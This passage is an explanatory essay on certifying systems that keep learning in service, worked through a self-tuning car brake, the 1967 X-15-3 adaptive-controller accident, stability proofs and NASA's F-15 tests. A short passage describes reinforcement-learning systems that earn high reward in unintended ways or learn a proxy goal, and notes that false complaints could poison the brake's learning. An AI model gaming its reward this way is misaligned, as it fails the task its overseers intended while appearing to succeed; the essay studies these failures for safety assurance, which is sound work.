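# Assuring systems that learn in operation: the decision loop and the learning loop

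## Two loops and what a certificate covers

An autonomous system selects actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, aircraft autopilots, underwater survey vehicles and software agents that run on large language models. Assurance means establishing justified confidence that such a system will behave safely. Traditionally, it has dealt with finished designs. A manufacturer builds and tests a controller, submits the evidence to an authority, and does not change the controller after the authority approves it.

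Learning disrupts that sequence because the system can keep changing after approval. A car maker can retrain its pedestrian-recognition software on video from customers' cars. A flight controller can adjust its settings in the air when ice or damage alters how the aircraft responds. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) explain in *Adaptive Control* that some processes have dynamics that nobody knows in advance, or that vary with time, and that a controller can keep up with them by adjusting its parameters in real time. The designer of a fixed controller has to assume those dynamics beforehand. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), note that such assumptions tend to be conservative, which reduces performance over much of the operating range. They add that adaptation may bring no benefit where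 engineers already know the dynamics well.

The price is an awkward object to approve. What flies next year may not be what passed the tests.

### Deciding and learning

Two processes run inside a system of this kind. The decision loop turns observations into actions:

u = π(x; θ)

Here x is the system's current estimate of its situation, u is the action, and π is the rule that maps x to u. The symbol θ stands for the rule's parameters, which could be a single threshold in a simple brake controller or millions of weights in a neural network. The action changes the situation, sensors measure the new situation, and the rule runs again, often many times a second.

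The learning loop changes θ:

θ(k+1) = U(θ(k), D(k))

The index k counts updates, D(k) is the data available for the next update, and U is the learning algorithm. Each update applies this equation once. θ also includes any stored memories that the system reads when choosing later actions.

D(k) is the troublesome term because the system partly produces it. A car that brakes early for every shadow accumulates records of early braking and very few of close approaches. θ(k) influences D(k), which determines θ(k+1), so an error can produce data that reinforces it. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes a related tension. Too much emphasis on controlling a process may leave the controller with too little to learn from, while too much emphasis on identifying the process may result in poor control.

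Control engineers have used this two-loop picture for decades. The same history describes an outer adaptive mechanism that adjusts the parameter θ of a standard feedback loop inside it. Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides, *Adaptive Control*, call the two the regular feedback loop and the parameter adjustment loop. "Decision loop" and "learning loop" are descriptive labels for the same two loops. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI from learning AI, and avoids "off-line" and "on-line" because readers might think of an internet connection. *Sufficiency of the learning process*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, does use "off-line" and "on-line", and treats the choice between them as an assurance decision. In medicine the usual words are "locked" and "adaptive".

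These vocabularies do not quite match. "Offline" describes where training happens, while "locked" describes whether the product changes in use. A model that its maker retrains in the laboratory every week is trained offline and locked between updates, but it still changes 52 times a year.

### From one parameter setting to the next

A certificate is an authority's finding that a defined system meets its safety requirements under defined conditions. For an autonomous vehicle the conditions make up its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the designers built the system and in which the authority allows it to operate: dry motorways in daylight below a stated speed, say. If E is that domain and R is the safety requirement, the finding has this form:

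for every condition e in E, the system with parameters θ(0) satisfies R.

Such a finding is often supported by an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) observe that developers usually write the argument before deployment, based on assumptions about the environment and the intended behaviour, and that learning in operation can invalidate a previously accepted case.

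The reason is that the formula contains only one value of θ, which is θ(0). If the parameters change, π becomes a different function, perhaps a better one, but the million kilometres of test driving were done with the old one. The authority also cannot work out in advance what the new function will be. Wilkinson and colleagues consider this a general weakness of adaptive systems, because engineers can predict such a system's performance only if they know its learning history, and at the time of approval that history has not happened yet.

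For a controller with one or two well-understood parameters, we may be able to prove that a small change in θ causes only a small change in behaviour, but for a neural network this is only an assumption. An update can leave the network's average accuracy unchanged and still alter its response to a rare input that matters.

There are two ways to extend the finding to θ(k). One is to gather fresh evidence for each new θ. The other is to establish R for a whole set S of parameter values, and then to show that updates never lead out of the set:

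if θ is in S, then U(θ, D) is in S, for every D that can occur.

That second statement is only about the learning loop, which certification research often sets aside. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) covers only systems that do not change behaviour in operation. According to *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, this restriction is built into the aviation software standards DO-178B and DO-178C, because their requirements-based testing rests on the assumption that the software does not adapt. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) more broadly criticises certification that considers only the decision to deploy and takes the design and its specifications as given.

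### A brake that learns from complaints

This example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its automatic brake acts after a delay of 0.2 s and then slows the car at 8 m/s². During the delay the car covers 4 m. Braking takes a further 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, so the car needs 29 m to stop.

The decision loop brakes when the predicted time to impact falls to a trigger θ. The factory setting for θ is 2.0 s, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. The learning loop lowers θ by 0.1 s whenever a driver reports that the car braked unnecessarily. Each reduction leaves 2 m less for braking.

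| Complaints | Trigger | Distance at trigger | Outcome at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 s | 40 m | stops with 11 m to spare |
| 3 | 1.7 s | 34 m | stops with 5 m to spare |
| 5 | 1.5 s | 30 m | stops with 1 m to spare |
| 6 | 1.4 s | 28 m | hits at 4 m/s |
| 7 | 1.3 s | 26 m | hits at about 7 m/s |

After six complaints, the delay leaves 24 m for braking, so the impact speed is √(20² − 2 × 8 × 24) = √16 = 4 m/s.

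The brake controller and the complaint handler each meet their own specification. The controller brakes when the time to impact reaches θ, and the handler subtracts 0.1 s for each complaint. The requirement that the car stop short of the obstacle applies to the two together, and a reviewer who checked either one alone would find no fault.

The service record shows little sign of the problem. For five updates the car stops every time from 20 m/s, complaints presumably fall, and anyone who watched only collisions and customer satisfaction would see an improving product. Meanwhile, the margin and the operational design domain are both shrinking. The highest speed from which the car can still stop is 16 × (θ − 0.2) m/s, which is 28.8 m/s at the factory setting and falls by 1.6 m/s with every complaint. If the authority had approved the car for speeds up to 28 m/s, the first update would have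 broken the certificate, five updates before the car first failed to stop from 20 m/s.

Now add a fixed lower bound. The shortest safe trigger at speed v, with delay d and deceleration a, is d + v/(2a), which here comes to 0.2 + 20/16 = 1.45 s. Let the learning loop compute

θ(k+1) = max(1.45, θ(k) − 0.1).

The sixth complaint now moves the trigger from 1.5 s to 1.45 s, which leaves the car 29 m, barely enough to stop. A seventh complaint has no effect. S is the range from 1.45 s to 2.0 s, and the bound keeps θ inside it whatever the complaints are. The authority can check the whole range by checking 1.45 s alone, because a longer trigger always gives the car more room to stop.

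Wilkinson and colleagues recommend the general form of this measure, which is to give each learned parameter a known and verifiable range. They also recommend detecting when a value leaves its range and having a fallback for that case. The idea is also standard in control theory, where Landau and colleagues call it projection and present it as one way to make parameter estimation robust.

The bound is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 44 m to stop, or a trigger of 2.2 s. A car with its trigger set at the 1.45 s bound would hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s, and even the factory setting would fail. In practice, a designer would also want some margin. A bound of 1.6 s would leave 3 m to spare on the dry road.

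Some systems allow no such bound. Wilkinson and colleagues consider controllers that recompute their own control settings from the aircraft's response, which might save an aircraft after severe damage. They warn that engineers may be unable to set limits on the parameters or name a safe setting to return to, so the argument may have to rest wholly on analysis done before deployment. Limits on each weight of a neural network are easy to impose, but an engineer can learn almost nothing about the output from them. An alternative is to limit the actions instead of the parameters, with a runtime gate that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones.

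### Failures that begin in the learning loop

The brake example contains a case of biased feedback. Drivers complain when the car brakes for nothing, but nobody complains about a trigger that has become too short until there is a crash. Until then, the data record only unnecessary braking, so updates can only shorten the trigger. Learning can also go wrong when the data contain too little information. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that an adaptive flight controller can drift away from a good setting when the flight includes no useful manoeuvres to learn from. Their remedy is to allow learning only when the signals carry enough information.

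Data can be corrupted by accident, as when a sensor fails or an adaptive process fits itself to noise in the measurements instead of to the aircraft. The corruption may also be deliberate. Six false complaints, from anyone able to file them, would be enough to make the example car unsafe.

Neural networks can suffer from catastrophic forgetting, which a single threshold cannot. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) defines this as the tendency of a learning system to lose what it learned earlier when it learns something new. A perception network that trains on a summer of new video might get better at recognising cyclists but worse at recognising snow-covered lane markings. A test on recent data would show only the improvement, which is a good reason to keep old test cases long after the system appears to have mastered them.

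Learning can also work correctly but pursue an objective nobody wanted. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) discusses this problem for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Designers find it hard to specify the reward correctly, and a robot may earn a high reward in an unintended way while failing at the task. The paper also describes a less obvious version, in which a programmer thinks the system has learned to reach the goal square on a grid, but it has learned to reach a green square because the goal was green in training. The complaint handler in the car has a cruder form of both problems, since it minimises complaints, which is not the same as minimising unnecessary braking, let alone harm.

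Finally, the adaptation can be unstable even with clean data and the right objective. Suppose the best setting is θ* and each update moves θ towards it by g times the remaining distance. Each step then multiplies the error by (1 − g). With g = 0.5, the error halves every time. With g = 2.5, the correction overshoots and the error is multiplied by −1.5, so an initial error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4. Real adaptive controllers are far more complicated, but the trade-off is similar. Wilkinson and colleagues report that a design tuned to adapt quickly can go through unacceptable transients, while a slower and steadier one may not reach a good setting in time. Control theorists have long studied this problem. Åström's 1987 survey, *Adaptive Feedback Control*, already covered stability and convergence analysis, and the mathematics is probably more mature for this failure than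 for the other four.

A range limit on θ caps some of this damage but does not fix any of it. With the 1.45 s bound, the example car still ends up at the worst setting the authority allows and stays there.

### Four arrangements

Developers and authorities can fit the learning loop around approval in four ways.

In the frozen arrangement, learning stops before the system enters service. The product carries a frozen model, which is a learned model whose parameters do not change in use, so the certificate for θ(0) stays relevant. Wilkinson and colleagues would still have the developer show that the updating mechanism is disabled, so that the system cannot become adaptive by accident. The example car would keep its 2.0 s trigger and continue to give false alarms.

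The evidence for a model can weaken even when the model stays the same, because the data it meets in service can differ from the data it was trained or tested on. This difference is called distribution shift. Ellis and colleagues make the related point that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, since relying on it means assuming that future data will mostly resemble past data.

With retraining and re-approval, the developer collects experience from service, trains a new version away from the product, and submits it to the authority for approval. Each version is frozen while in use and has its own certificate. For the car, engineers would study the complaints, propose 1.9 s, and submit new braking tests. The developer must update the assurance argument along with the software. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and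 colleagues (2026) want the written specifications of learned components to be versioned documents that change with the model, the training data and the operating domain. Re-approval is the most conservative way to let a system improve, but it becomes expensive when updates are frequent.

Under a pre-approved process, the authority examines the updating procedure U rather than θ. It does this once, sets limits on what may change, and agrees on a release test, which an update must pass before it replaces the version in use. For example, it might allow the car's maker to shorten the trigger to as little as 1.6 s, provided that each new value passes a braking trial on a track. The maker can then issue updates without a new application each time. The safety of each update then depends on the limits and the release test. If the trial takes place only at 20 m/s on dry asphalt, a trigger of 1.6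 s passes comfortably, even though a car with that trigger can no longer stop in time from speeds above 22.4 m/s.

In the last arrangement the system adapts during operation. The car shortens its own trigger on the road, and nobody reviews the new value before it takes effect. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) considers factory robots that learn new tasks by demonstration, and concludes that at least part of their certification must happen at runtime, alongside traditional certification. One suggestion is to constrain the learning so that it can produce only safe results. The paper also identifies a hazard during teaching, when a person stands next to a robot that is still learning.

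A pre-approved process produces a finished version before that version acts, so someone can test it, reject it, or go back to the previous one. When a system adapts in operation and its parameters change continuously, the first use of each new value is also its first trial. Assurance then has to come from proofs about U, limits like the 1.45 s bound, and monitors. Asaadi and colleagues accept that a system could revise its own safety argument as it runs, but they think revisions make more sense at well-defined points between missions, because the argument exists mainly to convince people.

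One product can combine these arrangements. A car could have a camera network that the maker retrains every quarter and a brake setting that adapts every minute. A single label for the whole car would hide the difference.

### Where state ends and learning begins

All of this assumes that one can tell a change in x from a change in θ. The difference is often obvious, but not always.

Take a position filter, the component that combines satellite fixes with the car's own motion to estimate where it is. A common design, the Kalman filter, works by repeated correction:

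new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction).

The estimate changes many times a second based on experience and affects every action the car takes. Still, nobody would ask for a new certificate each time the car moves. The estimate is ordinary state and belongs in x.

A very similar formula can estimate how strongly the car slows for a given brake pressure, and the controller can use the result to set its gain, the factor by which it converts an error into a correction. This is a textbook adaptive controller. The mathematics has barely changed. Landau and colleagues devote a section to the connection between the Kalman filter and recursive least squares, a standard method of estimating parameters. Yet most engineers would say that the first device tracks and the second learns.

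One can go further and combine x and θ into a single larger state. Under this definition, the adaptive controller is one fixed rule, and learning is no longer a separate process. The same redefinition works for a car that retrains its neural network overnight, since the training code is fixed too. Dual control, which Bernhardsson and Åström list among the adaptive schemes, deliberately does something similar. It selects actions partly for what they will reveal about unknown parameters, and it handles uncertainty about the situation and the parameters together.

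The equations alone therefore cannot establish whether a controller is adaptive. Wilkinson and colleagues decide this by where the new values come from. On their definition, a controller is adaptive if it refines its settings according to its own measured performance, but not if it looks them up by airspeed in a table that engineers worked out beforehand. Lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, make a similar distinction between gain scheduling, which sets parameters from direct measurements of the environment, and adaptation, which adjusts them continuously from regular measured signals.

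That definition works for most controllers, but a more useful test for assurance is whether the original evidence covered every value the changing quantity can take and every way it can move between values. The position filter passes because the tests and proofs covered a car anywhere in its domain. Engineers plan for sensor faults such as a bad satellite fix, and later readings normally correct the error, but a bad update to θ can persist until something removes it.

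The adaptive gain can pass, but the engineers have to bound it and analyse the controller over the whole interval, including while the gain is changing. A controller that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable if the setting changes fast enough. Wilkinson and colleagues also want analysis to show that returning from an out-of-range value to a safe default does not itself jolt the system dangerously. With that evidence, an authority could reasonably treat the gain as one more state variable.

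A retrained network fails the test under present methods, because the evidence covers one point in a space with perhaps millions of dimensions and the next update moves the network to a point nobody has examined. Wilkinson and colleagues judged the space of learned values too rich for testing to cover adequately. In 2016 they knew of no technique for dividing it into a manageable number of regions whose members behave alike, and they called for one. One check could then stand for many, as the check at 1.45 s does for the brake.

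## The X-15's self-adjusting flight control, 1967

The X-15-3 flew for six years with an adaptive gain in each axis. These gains contributed to the loss of the aircraft and its pilot, even though such gains have fixed limits and ought to be one of the easier kinds of learning to assure.

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet (13.7 km), and it climbed as high as 354,200 feet (108 km), above almost all of the atmosphere. In two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the control gains. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, a Minneapolis-Honeywell controller that adjusted its own gains. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014)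 calls it the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

### Finding the gain by looking for an oscillation

The MH-96 compared the rotation rate that the pilot requested with the rate that the gyroscopes measured, and moved the tail surfaces in proportion to the difference:

u = K × (requested rate − measured rate)

This is the decision loop, and the gain K is its θ. The request first passed through a simple "model" of how the aircraft should respond, a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.

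K had to vary because the effect of the control surfaces varied with dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, which ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot (about 90 kPa). In a simplified aircraft where moving the surface one degree produces L degrees per second of rotation, the aircraft achieves a fraction KL/(1 + KL) of the requested rate, which is 90% when KL is 9. If L falls to a tenth in thin air, K has to rise tenfold to keep the fraction at 90%. But K also has an upper limit, the critical gain. The surfaces take time to move, so if K is too high, each correction is late and large enough to cause the next error, and the loop oscillates.

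Engineers usually deal with this by scheduling K from airspeed and altitude. The MH-96 used neither to set K. Thompson and Welsh describe its learning loop in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. A device called the gain changer raised K until the servo-actuators, the hydraulic devices that drive the surfaces, began to oscillate slightly at their natural frequency. A filter picked out that frequency, a rectifier turned the size of the oscillation into a voltage, and a circuit compared the voltage with a fixed reference. Motors lowered K when the voltage was above the reference and raised it when the voltage was below. This kept K near the critical value as that value changed with speed and altitude. The design aimed for a gain margin, the factor by which K could still rise before instability, only slightly above 1.

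Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements could also produce signals at that frequency and reduce K unnecessarily. This was usually harmless, since the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain. A worse error could occur when a large, slow signal saturated the electronics and masked the small oscillation, because the gain changer would then raise K past the critical value.

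The MH-96 also used the gain, K, to arm and disarm the small rocket thrusters that turned the X-15 above the atmosphere, where the tail surfaces had no effect. It treated high gain as a sign of thin air. To save fuel, it armed the thrusters when the average gain reached 90% of maximum and disarmed them when it fell to 60%. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) records that engineers had already seen this go wrong on the ground simulator, where a sharp stick movement could lower K enough to switch the thrusters off. They filtered out large, slow stick inputs and made the switching logic tolerate brief dips in gain. These changes dealt with false signals caused by the pilot, but not those caused by electrical noise.

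### The record before the accident

The system first flew on 20 December 1961. Over 65 flights, including the last, it had two persistent failures that affected performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Maintenance technicians found another eight component failures that had not affected flight. Each channel had a duplicate, and if one failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. NASA's reliability models predicted 200 hours between failures, compared with 100 for the fixed-gain system.

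NASA claimed that the aircraft responded in nearly the same way at almost every aerodynamic flight condition, that the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance, and that the controller compensated for changes to the airframe. Simulator runs strongly supported the last claim, since handling remained acceptable even when engineers altered the simulated aircraft until nobody could fly it unaided. The flight evidence was more mixed. After technicians removed the lower rudder, two stabilising functions also had to be removed from the controller because the simulator suggested that they now made matters worse. NASA concedes that this counted against the claim, though restoring one of the functions later had no measurable effect.

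Pilots gave the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft similar ratings in most phases of flight. The ratings differed outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, where one X-15 pilot considered the adaptive aircraft vastly superior because it held its attitude and left him time for other tasks. Thompson and Welsh, however, saw no substantial improvement in handling overall and found that the system usually operated away from the critical gain.

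Earlier flights had also shown that excessive gain was dangerous. On two of them the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the incident NASA describes in detail, the pilot made a modest pitch command with some roll while the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value. The servos reached their speed limit, and because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, the pitch command left no capacity for roll control. The aircraft recovered. By the time of the last flight, the MH-96 was known to tend to oscillate near maximum gain.

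### Flight 3-65-97

The X-15 was to climb to 250,000 feet and carry out a full schedule of experiments. One of them, a moving probe in a wingtip pod, had never operated on a high-altitude flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr give this sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15-3 |
| 10:31:07 | The probe's motor begins arcing at about 90,000 ft and disturbs the electrical system |
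| 10:31:40 | Adams starts rocking the wings for an experiment, banks too far, and a slow yaw to the right begins |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing his pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:32:51 | Ground control announces the top of the climb, about 261,000 ft |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the thrusters |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
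| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in a 45-degree inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces begin a sustained oscillation |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The noise repeatedly drove K below the critical value and slowed its return. According to Thompson and Welsh, this would have mattered little lower in the atmosphere. On this flight, it kept the automatic thrusters disarmed for all but brief periods while the aircraft was above the atmosphere. No cockpit indicator showed Adams that they were disarmed. The thrusters had also just rearmed each time his schedule called for a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when he tested it.

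His main attitude display had two modes, and he had switched it to the one pilots used only occasionally. After he took over the thrusters by hand, he apparently read the display as if it were in its usual mode, and his corrections turned the nose further from the flight path. The automatic thrusters would have resisted the turn if they had been armed. At 10:33:25 ground control told him he was in "real good shape". The aircraft was sideways to its direction of travel as it descended through 240,000 feet, and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

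Some combination of Adams's control inputs and the aircraft's natural stability ended the spin at around 120,000 feet. By then K was at its maximum in every axis, because the large commands and rotation rates of the spin had masked the oscillation that would normally have reduced it. In a standard atmosphere, air at 60,000 feet is about 17 times as dense as at 120,000, so K needed to fall steeply as the aircraft descended, but it stayed high. This caused a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a roughly constant size. The control surfaces swept through 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second, as fast as they could move. At that rate a full cycle takes about 1.5 seconds, which allows about 11 cycles before the break-up. Adams could not effectively control pitch or roll, and the resulting forces broke the aircraft apart at about 60,000 feet.

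### Causes of the spin and causes of the break-up

A joint NASA and Air Force board, chaired by NASA's Donald Bellman, reported in January 1968. It attributed the loss of control mainly to Adams, saying he had been distracted, had misread a display and possibly had vertigo. It also noted that the electrical disturbance had degraded his controls. The board did not settle what role the adaptive controller had played. Dennehy and colleagues reopened the case in 2014, and one of their stated goals was to resolve lingering questions about how the aircraft's systems, including the MH-96, had failed.

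Control theorists reached a different conclusion. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) attributes the crash to flying an adaptive controller without guaranteed stability. That reading is understandable, but it treats two separate events as one. The aircraft went into a spin, and after recovering from it, broke apart from its own oscillations.

The MH-96 contributed to the spin, but Barshi and colleagues conclude that arcing from untested equipment precipitated the accident. They blame management for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and the aircraft's design and ground control together for failing to alert the pilot. They judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. They find no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the boost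 or the experimental manoeuvres. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise emphasises failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments that shaped the pilot's decisions. Adaptation played a part because K controlled the thrusters used for steering, so noise in a wingtip experiment could switch them off.

The MH-96 was much more directly responsible for the break-up. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to structural loads from the limit cycle that the controller induced. They add that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he went to manual control, as procedure required, and that he appears to have forgotten under an extreme workload. Thompson and Welsh also point to the hardware, writing that faster servos or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented this particular failure. Still, they write, the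 adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. Adams could not try to pull out of the inverted dive at nearly Mach 5 without a working controller, and it is uncertain whether anyone could have done so with one.

The best-known technical reconstruction needs to be read carefully for the same reason. In their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, then cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80% at 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, departed from its path near the top of the climb and developed a limit cycle. With a modern adaptive controller in place of the MH-96, it completed the flight. In 2010, they re-examined the accident with a controller of the same family in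 *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*.

The 80% loss is an assumption about what the electrical fault did, and it differs from Thompson and Welsh's account, in which noise lowered the gains and disarmed the thrusters. The real aircraft also came out of its spin and only then began to oscillate, whereas the simulated aircraft never left its spin. The simulation therefore shows that the MH-96 could not cope with one severe failure and that the newer design could. It does not support the 2008 paper's claim that all 200 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers. The redesign's ten operating points lay along the planned trajectory, far from the conditions of a spin.

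### A proof for one state

The modern controller did have something the MH-96 lacked, a mathematical proof of stability. The standard argument fits on a page if the aircraft has one state x, say its pitch rate, and one unknown number a:

dx/dt = a·x + u

If a is positive, x grows by itself and the aircraft is unstable. The designer wants x to follow a reference model x_m, which responds smoothly to the pilot's command r at a chosen speed λ > 0:

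dx_m/dt = −λ·x_m + λ·r

The decision loop is u = −k·x + λ·r. With k = k* = a + λ, the aircraft would behave exactly like the model, but nobody knows a. So the learning loop adjusts k from the tracking error ε = x − x_m:

dk/dt = γ·ε·x

where γ sets the speed of learning. Write κ = k − k* for the unknown error in the gain. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's, and replacing x_m with x − ε, gives

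dε/dt = −λ·ε − κ·x.

The first term shrinks the error. The second can do anything, since κ and x can have either sign. The trick is to find a single quantity, a Lyapunov function, that measures both errors together and can never increase:

V = ε²/2 + κ²/(2γ)

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = ε·(−λ·ε − κ·x) + (κ/γ)·(γ·ε·x) = −λ·ε²

because the two terms in κ·ε·x cancel. V cannot grow, so neither error can grow without limit. As long as the command r is bounded, every signal in the loop is too. The total of λ·ε² over all time cannot exceed the starting value of V, and since ε cannot change arbitrarily fast, it must go to zero. The gain k need not reach k*. If the pilot asks for nothing and x settles at zero, k simply stops where it is.

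One of the cancelling terms comes from the decision loop and the other from the learning loop. The proof is about the two loops combined, because neither makes V fall without the other.

Suppose a = 2 and λ = 3, so k* = 5, and start with k = 0 and no tracking error. Then V starts at 25/(2γ), and ε can never exceed 5/√γ, which is 5 when γ = 1 and 0.5 when γ = 100. In theory, faster learning always tightens the bound. This is not guaranteed on real hardware, because the proof assumes that the aircraft has one state, a stays constant, measurements are clean, and the full command u reaches the aircraft at once.

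### Saturation and missing dynamics

Now let the surface produce at most 10 units of control in either direction. At x = 6 the unstable aircraft accelerates away at 2 × 6 = 12, and the most the surface can do is subtract 10. No value of k can help. If Δ is the difference between the control that arrives and the control that the loop requested, then

dV/dt = −λ·ε² + ε·Δ

and the last term can be positive. Meanwhile ε and x are both positive, so the learning rule continues to increase k, although a higher gain cannot get any more out of a surface already at its limit.

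Dydek and colleagues use a known correction. The controller calculates how much of the tracking error comes from Δ, subtracts it, and learns only from the remaining error. The cancellation then works again for that error, and k stays bounded. But the controller still can't recover from x = 6. For an unstable aircraft, the guarantee can cover only states from which the hardware is strong enough to bring the aircraft back.

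Their published model treats saturation as a 30-degree limit on how far a surface can deflect. The X-15-3 was lost while its surfaces were at a limit on how fast they could move. If a command stays within 30 degrees but changes too quickly for the surface to follow, the surface can lag far behind, and the deflection correction is then zero even though the surface is in the wrong place.

A surface that lags its command is an example of unmodelled dynamics, behaviour of the real system that the designer's equations leave out. In the 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues published the classic counterexample. In control engineers' notation, where s stands for a rate of change, the designer believes the system to be 2/(s + 1), which has one state. The real system is

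2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The extra factor has almost no effect on slow signals and delays fast ones. It looks like the sort of detail a designer can ignore. With feedback gain k, stability depends on the roots of these equations:

designer's model: s + 1 + 2k = 0

real system: s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

The first is stable for every positive k, but the second is stable only if 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458k, which means k is below about 17. At that value the loop oscillates at √259, or about 16.1, radians per second.

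The controller in the counterexample learns two gains, k on the measured output and l on the command, and nothing in its learning rule keeps k below the stability limit of 17. For a constant command, any pair with l = k + 0.5 makes the output settle at the correct value, so good tracking does not determine k. With a small persistent disturbance at 16.1 radians per second, the measured output appears in both the error and the signal that multiplies it. Their product then has a positive average, so k slowly rises and l follows. The loop also amplifies the disturbance more as k rises, by a factor of two at k = 8.5, so the rise accelerates. Tracking looks fine for most of this time, but the system goes unstable once k passes 17. Rohrs and colleagues also obtained instability from commands at the critical frequency.

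Projection, the parameter bound from the brake example, fixes the drift. Suppose the designer forbids k above 10. When k reaches 10 and the rule would raise it further, the update stops. The proof still holds if k* is below the bound. At the bound, κ is positive or zero, and ε·x is positive because the rule would have raised k, so the term −κ·ε·x, which no longer cancels, cannot increase V. Dydek and colleagues include a similar bound in their learning law. The idea extends to many parameters, including the weights in NASA's F-15 neural-network flight tests, though choosing sensible limits is harder there.

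Someone still has to know that the danger starts at 17, which takes at least a rough idea of the dynamics that the model left out. The MH-96 already had a maximum gain, which was safe in thin air but unsafe in the dive because the critical gain had fallen. To protect the X-15 at every height, a bound would have had either to vary with the flight condition, which would have required the air-data measurements that the adaptive design was meant to eliminate, or to be too low for good performance during re-entry.

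Ordinary stability margins are not enough to assure an adaptive controller either. With k fixed at 8.5, the Rohrs system has a gain margin of two. Dydek points out that such margins describe linear systems, and that an adaptive controller behaves like one only after its parameters have settled. The parameters are most likely to be changing during a demanding manoeuvre, when the aircraft is also most likely to meet large disturbances.

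### Why checking each loop is not enough

Checking settings one at a time can miss instability caused by switching between them, as a toy system with two quantities, p and q, shows. Under setting A, each step replaces p with 2q and sets q to zero. Under setting B, each step replaces q with 2p and sets p to zero. If either setting is held, both quantities reach zero within two steps, so a reviewer would pass both settings. But if q starts at 1 and the settings alternate, A gives p = 2, B gives q = 4, A gives p = 8, and the values keep doubling without limit, even though the learning loop uses only approved settings.

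The X-15-3 had a more physical version of the problem. Its decision loop was stable when the gain, K, was fixed at a value suited to the flight condition, and its gain changer found roughly the right gain when the servos were not saturated. But too high a gain could saturate the servos, and saturation hid the oscillation that should have brought the gain down. A low reading from the filter could then mean that K was either too low or much too high, and in either case the gain changer raised K or left it at maximum.

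To assure the two loops separately, the developer therefore has to show that the decision loop is safe for each permitted θ and that updates stay within the permitted set. The developer also has to show that the evidence driving the updates still moves θ in the right direction when the decision loop is performing badly, including when actuators are saturated, sensors have failed or parameters are in the middle of a change. For an adaptive controller with a Lyapunov proof, the cancellation of the two κ·ε·x terms is the core of this additional argument, but only under the proof's assumptions. Where there is no such proof or its assumptions don't hold, the argument has to come from analysis or tests of the two loops running together.

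NASA had a rig for such tests, with real servos and a full-size mock-up of the control system, and rate limiting in roll had appeared on it before the first flight. The X-15-3 also had fixed-gain channels running alongside the adaptive ones as a fallback. The fallback gave satisfactory emergency performance throughout the flight envelope, and Adams could have reduced the gain by hand. But the aircraft had no independent trigger to reduce the gain automatically. A monitor that cut K to its minimum whenever the surfaces kept moving at 26 degrees per second would not have depended on the filter.

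## NASA's F-15 neural-network flight tests

The X-15-3's controller adjusted one gain in each axis. In 2006 NASA flew an F-15 fighter whose controller adjusted 23 weights, and this aircraft had automatic monitors that could disconnect the learning part. The flights were part of the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) project, which aimed to develop a controller that could keep a damaged aircraft flyable without any information about the damage.

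The test aircraft was an NF-15B with an extra pair of control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wings. It had no mechanical linkage between the stick and the control surfaces. Four redundant computer channels ran the ordinary control laws. A single research computer ran the learning networks, with no duplicate to override its output if it failed.

### Which networks learned in flight

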